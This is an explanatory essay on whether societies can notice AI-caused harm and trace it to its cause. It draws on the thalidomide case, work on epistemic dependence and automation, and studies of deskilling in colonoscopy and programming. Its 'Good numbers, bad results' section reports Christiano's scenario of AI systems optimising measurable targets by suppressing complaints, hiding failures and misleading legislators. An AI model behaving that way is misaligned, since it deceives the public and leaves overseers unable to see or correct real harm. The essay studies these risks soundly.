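# Can societies notice harm caused by AI and trace it to its cause?

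## What does a society need in order to notice a harm and find its cause?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, together with its institutions and records, to solve problems and correct its own mistakes. Doctors use it when they stop prescribing a drug that hurts their patients, and airlines use it when they change a procedure after a crash. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human thought, can also cause harm, and people need collective intelligence to find and correct that harm. AI is unusual because many of the people who would have to spot the harm now use AI in their own work, which may make them worse at spotting it.

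Correcting a mistake begins with noticing that something has gone wrong, before anyone knows why. Attribution means establishing what caused the harm. A nurse who sees that patients on one corridor keep falling has noticed something. The hospital has attributed the falls once it can show that a new floor polish caused them. Whether anyone deserves blame for buying the polish or owes the patients money is a separate question, and a court may well find that nobody does.

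Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Offloading need not cause deskilling, and some lost skills are little missed. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives the example of calculating with logarithm tables. Yao's harder case is a physician who no longer does every calculation by hand but must still understand enough to notice when a number makes no clinical sense.

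### Five steps from a harm to its cause

The path from an injury to a known cause usually has five steps:

1. Someone observes an anomaly, a thing that does not fit what they expect.
2. That person reports it to somebody who can keep a record or act.
3. Somebody pools the reports, so that scattered oddities become a pattern.
4. Somebody compares the pattern with what would have happened without the suspected cause.
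5. Somebody tests rival causes that could have produced the same pattern.

In practice, investigators return to earlier steps and do several at once. People most easily skip the comparison in the fourth step, because a large number of cases already feels like proof. The comparison requires knowing the exposure, which is how much contact a population has had with the suspected cause. Twenty injuries would be alarming if a product had a hundred users, but might be coincidence if it had ten million.

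### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961

The thalidomide case shows all five steps and how long they can take. The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed the drug as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It went on sale without a prescription in West Germany on 1 October 1957, and reached the British market in April 1958, according to UNSW Embryology's *Abnormal Development*. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that companies distributed it in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children had severe malformations.

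Doctors treating patients made the first observations. The typical injury was phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk with little or no arm or leg between. Two German physicians, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, described the new type of malformation in 1960 (Lenz and Knapp, 1962, *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*). In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride saw three malformed babies at one hospital and by the middle of 1961 suspected thalidomide. The first affected child had been born more than four years earlier, on 25 December 1956, before the drug was on the market, according to a 1992 lecture by Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician who did most to solve the case (reprinted in part in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*).

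Reporting went badly. McBride telephoned Distillers, the drug's British seller, but accounts conflict about how the company's Australian staff responded, and no documents resolve the conflict. Lenz says that the company's Liverpool office received the news from Australia on 21 November 1961. Reports of a different injury, nerve damage, spread more effectively. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* summarises a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in which a British doctor, Leslie Florence, had described patients whose feet and hands tingled after months on thalidomide and who recovered when they stopped taking it. News of the nerve damage reached the popular press, where it had an unexpected benefit.

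Lenz had spent months visiting affected families, often with Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of one of the children, but the two had found no obvious cause. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* reports that on 11 November 1961 a mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. The next day a father told Lenz he thought Contergan was to blame, because he had read that the tablets could harm nerves. Lenz then reexamined the other families' cases with Contergan in mind. By 16 November, according to his own dating, he was sure enough to warn Grünenthal by telephone.

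This door-to-door work already pooled cases, and institutions then did so on a larger scale. On 18 November Lenz spoke at a paediatricians' meeting in Düsseldorf, in a session on phocomelia cases from around the country. As reports multiplied, a team from four universities set out to check every malformed birth, according to Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare*.

According to McCredie's *The thalidomide story*, Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. If nine in ten of all pregnant women in Hamburg had been taking the drug, that figure would not have implicated it. So Lenz compared how often the defect occurred among mothers who used the drug with its expected frequency in the general population. Lenz and Knapp also found that the new malformations affected 0.17% of Hamburg newborns while other malformations had not become more common,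 which makes it unlikely that doctors had simply begun to record birth defects more carefully. Cases also varied by country. McCredie notes that West Germany had thousands and East Germany none, and that Canada had more than 150 and the United States almost none. The US Food and Drug Administration had never approved the drug because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied that it was safe.

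Even finding out who had taken the drug was hard. The Scottish doctor A. L. Speirs asked ten mothers of malformed babies about their medicines and got vague or negative answers, as Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* also relates. Schulte-Hillen's wife at first could not remember taking a tablet, then recalled a sedative on the day of her father's funeral. When McCredie, a radiologist, later studied proven Australian cases, the proof was a prescription or pill bottle that somebody had kept.

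Lenz also considered X-rays, radiation from television sets, nuclear fallout and attempted abortions as possible causes, and rejected them all. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reported his 1968 testimony to a German court that phocomelia had risen on a curve parallel to thalidomide sales, about eight months behind. The delay fits the dangerous period in pregnancy, which Lenz and Knapp put between the 27th and 40th day after conception, seven to eight months before birth. The epidemic stopped about eight months after the drug left the market. Any other cause would have had to follow the same timetable and been limited to the same countries.

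Identifying the cause was not enough to get the drug withdrawn. At meetings with Lenz and health officials on 20, 21 and 24 November, Grünenthal's representatives raised the possibility of legal action and offered only a warning label. A newspaper broke the story on Sunday 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug that day, according to MyJoyOnline. Distillers followed within days. McBride's letter to *The Lancet*, often remembered as the warning that ended the affair, appeared on 16 December, after both companies had acted.

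Grünenthal's lawyers later argued that statistics cannot prove causation and that nobody could link thalidomide to a malformation without knowing how it worked in the body. Lenz replied that medicine cannot use such perfectionism, and pointed to monkeys in which the drug had produced the same defects. Lenz had the stronger argument, since in 2015, 47 years later, Vargesson still called the mechanism unclear but the causal link beyond doubt. The prosecutors also treated cause and blame separately. They set out to show first that thalidomide had caused the harm, and only then that executives had been negligent, though no court ever convicted the executives.

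The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, attributes the discovery to the defect being visually striking and almost unheard of. McBride and Lenz would have had no reason to notice a drug that made a common, invisible complaint a fifth more frequent. The discovery therefore doesn't show that a system for detecting harm was working, even slowly. Governments seem to have drawn the same lesson, since they later set up schemes such as Britain's Yellow Card, which pools doctors' reports of even unproven suspicions about a drug.

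### Causes in a population and causes in one case

"Thalidomide causes malformations" is a claim about general causation, which is whether a kind of exposure raises the rate of a kind of harm in a population. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some people who get it never smoked. "Thalidomide caused this child's malformation" is a claim about single-case causation, which is whether a particular act or fault caused a particular harm. A mechanic who says a car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding is also making a single-case claim, about that car.

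Proving that a drug can cause a harm does not prove that it caused a particular person's injury. It was already settled that thalidomide could harm unborn children when compensation money arrived in the 1970s, but assessors still had to decide, child by child, who was a victim of the drug. McCredie describes new claimants with no proven exposure, and mothers who had once denied taking the tablets but now said they had. Vargesson points out that some of the same damage also occurs in conditions unrelated to thalidomide. Lawyers and scientists have formal tests for both kinds of claim. Tests of a claim about a population require rates and comparison groups, while tests of a claim about a single case require a detailed record of events.

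### Why nobody can do it alone

The philosophy paper *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opens with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, starting with the examples of the smoker and the stalling car. Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after long training.

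Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher has good evidence that a remedy does not work, and a patient has good reason to think the researcher has looked into it properly. The patient then has good reason to believe the researcher, even without seeing the studies or being able to follow them. Hardwig also argues that laypeople who insist on thinking everything through alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Laypeople can check an expert's standing, but mostly by asking other experts.

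Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups in different regions then sorted through 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig suggests that in such cases the community may know the result even though no single member does.

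Other philosophers have disputed parts of this. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) accepts that people depend on experts but denies that laypeople are left with no evidence. More important for tracing harm, Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* argues that laypeople may defer to experts, but experts should keep judging the evidence for themselves. Hardwig's own argument needs something like this. He says that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and that biased experts get found out because their peers can test their arguments. Either condition can fail without anyone further down the chain being able to tell.

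Chains of trust failed with thalidomide. Pregnant women trusted their doctors, and many doctors trusted the makers' assurances. McCredie recounts that Distillers, a whisky company new to medicines, bought the British rights believing Grünenthal had tested the drug properly. Each link was reasonable enough on Hardwig's terms, yet nobody at the end of the chain had evidence that the drug was safe in early pregnancy. An independent check exposed the mistake. Such a check does not share the sources, tools or errors of the thing it tests, and Lenz got his evidence from the families. He too depended on others, from the mother who mentioned a tablet to the colleagues who knew how rare phocomelia ought to be, and none of them could have done all the work alone.

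### Three kinds of harm from AI

Different kinds of AI harm make different parts of this process difficult. Sudden incidents are the easiest to notice. When a driverless car hits a cyclist, or hospital software prints ten times the right dose, there is a time, a place and an injured person. The main difficulty is finding out whether that particular incident was caused by the software, the data it received, the person supervising it or some combination of these.

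Slow, diffuse harms, like those of smoking, are harder to notice than a crash. For example, a program for screening job applicants might turn away slightly more good candidates from one part of a city than human recruiters did. Each rejection would look ordinary, and no applicant could see the pattern from a single letter. Only someone with pooled records, a count of the applicants the program screened, and a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it could find the pattern.

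The remaining kind of harm is damage to the ability to notice harm. If the paediatricians of 1961 had no longer known what an ordinary year of births looked like, the same children would have been injured, but the alarm would have come later or not at all. Yao describes a similar loss, called "capacity dissolution", in which people go on receiving good essays, diagnoses or decisions while losing the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. It differs from deskilling because it can happen while specialists keep their skills and a formal route of appeal still exists. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it cannot show how common the loss is. It does explain why the loss would be hard to notice, because the first signs look like improvements, such as cleaner essays, fuller hospital records and quicker decisions. People would discover the loss only when something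 went wrong and somebody had to work out why.

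## Why might dependence on AI hide the harm that AI does?

People can usually relearn a skill that a tool has taken over, as long as somebody notices that it has gone. The worry about AI is that people would lose the abilities they need in order to notice, and so would carry on relying on a system that harms them. The argument has five premises:

1. Relying on AI for a task gives people less practice at it.
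2. People with less practice become worse at finding errors in that kind of work.
3. When many people and institutions rely on the same few systems, they lose checks that used to be independent of one another.
4. With weaker checks, more of the harm that AI does passes unnoticed, or people blame it on something else.
5. People do not cut back on AI because of harm that they have not traced to it.

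If all five hold, people go on relying on AI, or rely on it more, and get even less practice.

The first four premises are empirical. Almost by definition, people who hand over a task get less practice at it, although someone who corrects AI drafts all day does practise correcting. Experiments can show whether less practice makes people worse at finding errors. Researchers can also measure whether different systems make the same mistakes, which matters if one system is supposed to check another. The claim that weaker checks let more harm through is the hardest to test, because testing it requires counting harms that nobody noticed. The fifth premise is mostly common sense, but people may cut back on AI for unrelated reasons, such as cost or dislike.

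The size of each effect also matters. If people lose only a little skill while AI makes fewer mistakes every year, all five premises could be true and the total harm could still shrink. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in an AI catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same caution applies here, since an experiment in which students forget their algebra would not show that a regulator will miss a dangerous product.

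### Operators who only watch

Long before modern AI, engineers worried that people who lose practice at a task also get worse at finding errors in it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over if it failed. A skilled operator can move the plant smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct, so the readings swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when the computer fails. If the readings then swing, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's own clumsy corrections.

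Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. Some people already worried that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. A similar problem could mislead researchers who study AI. Doctors who trained before AI may keep catching its errors for years, and researchers who studied them would learn little about the doctors who come after them.

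Monitoring an automated plant is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. The problem gets worse if a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than people do, and Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an "impossible task". The operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the two disagree.

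Automation can also hide the evidence. If a controller keeps refilling a leaking tank, for example, the level will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge described this as automatic control "camouflaging" a failure by correcting for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge also suspected that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to act and so get less of the practice that frequent alarms would give them.

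*Ironies of Automation* does not estimate how many faults operators miss. It also concerns industrial plants, which are a fairly favourable setting for noticing faults because they have target values and a total breakdown is easy to recognise. Someone supervising a program that screens job applicants has no target value for how many good candidates the program should let through.

### Good numbers, bad results

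Bainbridge's operators could assume that nobody had trained the computer to make the dials look good, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano dropped that assumption in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. Actually preventing crime is much harder to measure. A police force that used powerful AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Legislators might get convincing stories about solved problems while the public became less able to see the real ones. The records would then be misleading, so the checks would fail even if investigators kept all their skills.

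Christiano expected people to catch such problems at first and respond with better measures and new restrictions. Later the repair work would become too complicated for people to do unaided, so they would hand it to AI trained on some other measurable goal. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Well-informed people would have good reason to disagree, because the population would be getting richer for a while.

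Christiano also thought that societies might not pay for expensive precautions until they had seen a clear warning, and that a society good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one. The first clear warning could then be many automated systems failing together. This resembles Bainbridge's worry about successful plants, because in both cases reliability deprives people of experience they will need later. Christiano's post is a scenario about future systems and contains no data.

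### From the workplace to the whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces the work, people lose influence they may not have known they had. For instance, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

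Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop this, and answer "Not necessarily". Most of their reasons are about why people might fail to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and firms that refuse to automate lose out to firms that do. A society could therefore correctly trace a harm to AI and still fail to correct it, which would be a serious problem but a different one from hidden harm.

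Some of their other points do concern noticing:

- Firms and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, so the skill can decline before anyone relies on AI for it.
- Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI may produce subtler versions faster than people can learn to recognise them.
- Officials may find AI decisions too complex to review without yet more AI, in which case the review may not be an independent check.
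- Economic growth may hide the loss of influence.

Sahoo takes the idea of a hidden loss further in *Memetic Capture* (2026). People can in principle recognise that they have lost money or political power, Sahoo argues, but culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge a cultural loss, so they may never feel one. People inside the changed culture could not tell a loss that nobody feels from no loss at all, so researchers could test the claim only against something outside that culture, such as older records or a community that had not adopted AI.

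Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe three ways AI could damage people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well: by persuading and manipulating people, by taking over their thinking, and through feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on an ever narrower range of ideas. They expect each of these to make the others worse. They warn that humanity may need to act before it loses the capacity to deal with AI's risks, which comes close to the conclusion of the five-premise argument. They present this as a risk, and they also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default.

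Evidence on how such slow losses unfold is still limited, according to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The five premises do not depend on that assumption. For example, a hospital could lose the ability to catch a system's errors even if the system never improved.

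### A toy calculation

Small losses at each step of an investigation can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of the five steps from a harm to its cause succeeds 90% of the time and that one failure ends the investigation. The chance of finding the cause is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each step succeeds only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so investigators find a little over half as many causes.

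A separate investigation makes up for most of this. If doctors and an insurer's statisticians work independently and each have a 33% chance of succeeding, both fail about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so at least one succeeds about 55% of the time.

The benefit shrinks if both groups depend on the same AI system for some of the steps. Suppose a shared step either works for both groups or fails for both. If they share *k* of the five steps, the chance that at least one group finds the cause is 0.8ᵏ × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ)²].

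| Steps that both groups share | Chance that at least one finds the cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 33% |

Sharing one step costs little. If the groups share everything, the second investigation adds nothing, although from outside there still seem to be two.

All these percentages are invented, and in practice the steps are not independent even within one investigation. A striking injury is easier to observe, and doctors are also more likely to report it and to remember similar cases. Suppose that every step always succeeds for half of all harms, the striking ones, and that each step succeeds 80% of the time for the other half. The average for each step is still 90%, but investigators now find about 66% of causes instead of 59%. Their overall record can therefore be good even though they find the causes of only about a third of the subtle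 harms.

Investigators can also try again after a failed inquiry. If a new inquiry started every year with an independent 33% chance of success, the average wait for a success would be about three years, compared with less than two at 59%. Lost skill might therefore delay discovery rather than prevent it, though delay can still do serious harm, as it did in the thalidomide case.

Finally, AI might improve some steps while people get worse at others. If AI made pooling and comparing flawless, the success rate of each of the other three steps could fall from 90% to about 84% before investigators found fewer causes than before. AI's reliability at pooling and comparing therefore matters as much as how much skill people lose.

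### Writing, calculators and specialists

People have had similar fears about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful, and calculators prompted a similar worry about arithmetic. Yet writing made harm much easier to trace. Old prescriptions, for example, helped to prove thalidomide cases. According to *AI as Part of Self* (2026), people who hand memory or calculation to a tool have often reorganised their work and specialised, with no general mental decline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that tools other than AI can also reduce practice, and that researchers have not yet established that conversational AI causes lasting offloading of mental work.

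Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate and what the answer means, whereas AI can increasingly do all three. *AI as Part of Self* similarly argues that generative AI can search for evidence, filter it, combine it and present a conclusion in one place, so users have fewer occasions to doubt what they are reading. Somebody who has forgotten long division can still see that a £4,000 grocery bill must be wrong, but the fear is that AI will make people lose this sense of what is plausible.

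The reply shows only that AI could do a kind of damage that calculators did not, not that it is doing so. The history of earlier tools gives some reason to expect people to adapt, but calculators are a poor guide in one respect. They hardly ever get a sum wrong, so people lost little when they could no longer check the answers.

Specialisation gives another reason to doubt that dependence on AI hides harm. Few people understand most of what they depend on, as Hardwig pointed out, and society manages anyway. A patient who never could read an X-ray loses no skill when software reads it. But Hardwig's chains of trust have to end with somebody who has the evidence, and with AI there might be no such person. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible future in which people depend completely on AI for expertise in fields they can no longer follow. A single AI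 model may also advise radiologists, lawyers and engineers alike, whereas human specialists have varied training and make varied mistakes. If this reply to the doubt is right, the skills that matter most are those of the experts who check AI's work, and a general decline in laypeople's skills would be weaker evidence that dependence hides harm.

### Would people turn against AI?

People might stop trusting AI once they saw it doing harm. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch it to manual. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a society with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better AI and to undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media. A society that had lost the power to do this would soon lose control altogether. Either way, a long,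 half-noticed decline would be unlikely. Christiano, who wrote the post, said in the same discussion that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Resistance works best against harm that people can see and attribute, so it answers the argument well for crashes and other sudden incidents but less well for slow, diffuse harms. Christiano expected many people in his scenario to sense that something was wrong and demand reform, but not to direct it at the right problems. The public could also wrongly blame AI, for example for job losses caused by a recession, and abandon a system that was doing good. Shulman's repairs likewise require a person or an AI to find out what needs repairing.

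### Did the decline come first?

The premises assume that people and institutions could find errors until they came to rely on AI, and some accounts start from the same assumption. Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments, economies and cultures are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. In Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each round of decisions that bypasses people weakens an institution's judgement, until nobody has the expertise to contest the AI's decisions.

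Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), have a lower opinion of existing institutions. They point out that organised and wealthy groups have long had better access to government, and that AI makes existing weaknesses like this worse. They give the example of a public consultation in which an agency has confirmed that every letter comes from a real person. Before AI, officials could treat a fluent, well-argued letter as a rough but good enough sign that its writer knew and cared about the subject. Once everybody writes with AI, fluency is no longer a reliable sign of this, and officials may misjudge public opinion even though no letter is fraudulent.

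Weak oversight may also lead to dependence on AI, rather than result from it. An inspectorate that has lost experienced staff to budget cuts has more reason to buy AI than a fully staffed one. Someone who later found that heavy users of AI were bad at spotting errors might blame AI for damage the cuts had done. Societies also didn't reliably trace harm to its cause before AI. Doctors identified thalidomide as a cause of birth defects largely because the defects were so unusual.

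AI dependence could hide more harm if institutions were good at tracing harm before they adopted AI. In the toy calculation, lowering the success rate of each step from 90% to 80% cuts the share of causes found from 59% to 33%. If institutions were already so weak that each step succeeded only 60% of the time, they would find 8% of causes, and a drop to 50% would leave 3%. In that case, most harm would have gone unexplained even without AI, and giving up AI would reveal little of it. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know how many errors an institution caught before it adopted AI, and compare it with a similar institution that adopted AI later or not at all. Institutions that have not yet adopted AI can still record how many errors they catch without it.

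## Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

Several research groups have measured how well people work without AI after using it. The studies measured three different things, though news reports tend to describe all the results as deskilling. Some tested whether experts lose a skill. Others tested whether novices fail to acquire one, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". Still others took an AI assistant away and tested people minutes later, when they may just have been less willing to make an effort.

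These effects differ in how hard they are to repair. Someone who is only annoyed at losing an AI assistant may be back to normal the next day. A doctor who is out of practice can practise again, but one who never learned to read a scan has to be taught from the beginning.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a definition that makes the measurements easier to compare. It sets a person's unaided decisions after a period of AI assistance against the unaided decisions that the same person would have made at that point without ever having had the assistance:

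λ = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance if the person had never used it

A negative λ means deskilling, and a positive λ means the person has learned something from using AI. If an expert would have scored 80 without AI but scores 70 after a year with it, λ is −10. A trainee who improves from 40 to 50 in the same year, while classmates without AI reach 60, also has a λ of −10. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a year of AI, so researchers need a comparable group that did not use it. Comparing scores before and after AI use is weaker, because other things also change over time.

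### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

In late 2021 four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28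 years' experience on average.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Other changes could still explain the drop. The trial assigned days at random only after the software had arrived, so the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Poland also suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The clinics could then take more people off their waiting lists, which changed the mix of patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a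 loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

When the doctors in the study used the AI software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below their rate of 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in those trials had got worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. But the same figures would appear if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

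The drop was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The study provides no sign that doctors overlooked more of the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But these findings are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

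Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. A doctor would presumably need less time to start searching the edges of the screen again than to relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

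### Did anyone find the same drop elsewhere?

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Researchers in Norway and Japan have looked for a similar drop and not found one.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory report.

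| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The estimate from Poland was 0.69, which is outside that interval. These Norwegian doctors could have got slightly worse, but probably not by as much as the Polish doctors appeared to, although the two studies counted different things. The results for inexperienced doctors are less certain, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase.

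Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

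The Japanese results fit the idea of a temporary effect less well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it, as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which covers 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving at finding them unaided, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The study also lacks the comparison group required by the definition above, which is similar doctors who never used AI.

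These studies make a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely, at least over a few months or years. But none of them tested what happens when experts stop practising. The Polish and Japanese doctors did roughly half their examinations without AI, and a doctor using AI still has to steer the camera and look at the screen.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered one group and one system, but it suggests that experts can lose skills they don't use for long enough. Nobody has yet used generative AI at work for as long as these accountants used their system.

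### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence that novices learn less with AI is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. The others had the instructions and could search the web. Everybody then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

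The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an educational experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, but none knew anything about the Trio library beforehand. The experiment therefore concerns whether people with related skills fail to learn a new one, not whether they lose skills they already have.

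Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens to find out why the groups differed. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing those required understanding how the library worked. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they fixed errors themselves.

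They also sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
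| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who used AI to find and fix errors were the slowest and scored worst on the quiz. Those who asked for explanations did about as well as programmers without AI, or better. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Curious people may both ask for explanations and do well on quizzes, and programmers who were badly confused from the start would have had more errors to ask about. The table therefore cannot show that changing how somebody uses AI would raise their score.

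The experiment had other limits. It lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for years would have more reason to learn it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less chance to learn when they use newer tools that write and run code by themselves, because those tools leave them even less to do.

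### School mathematics

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics in the ordinary way, some used an open chatbot that would supply answers, and some used a tutoring chatbot that guided them without simply giving the solution. On the practice problems, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those who practised in the ordinary way, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher.

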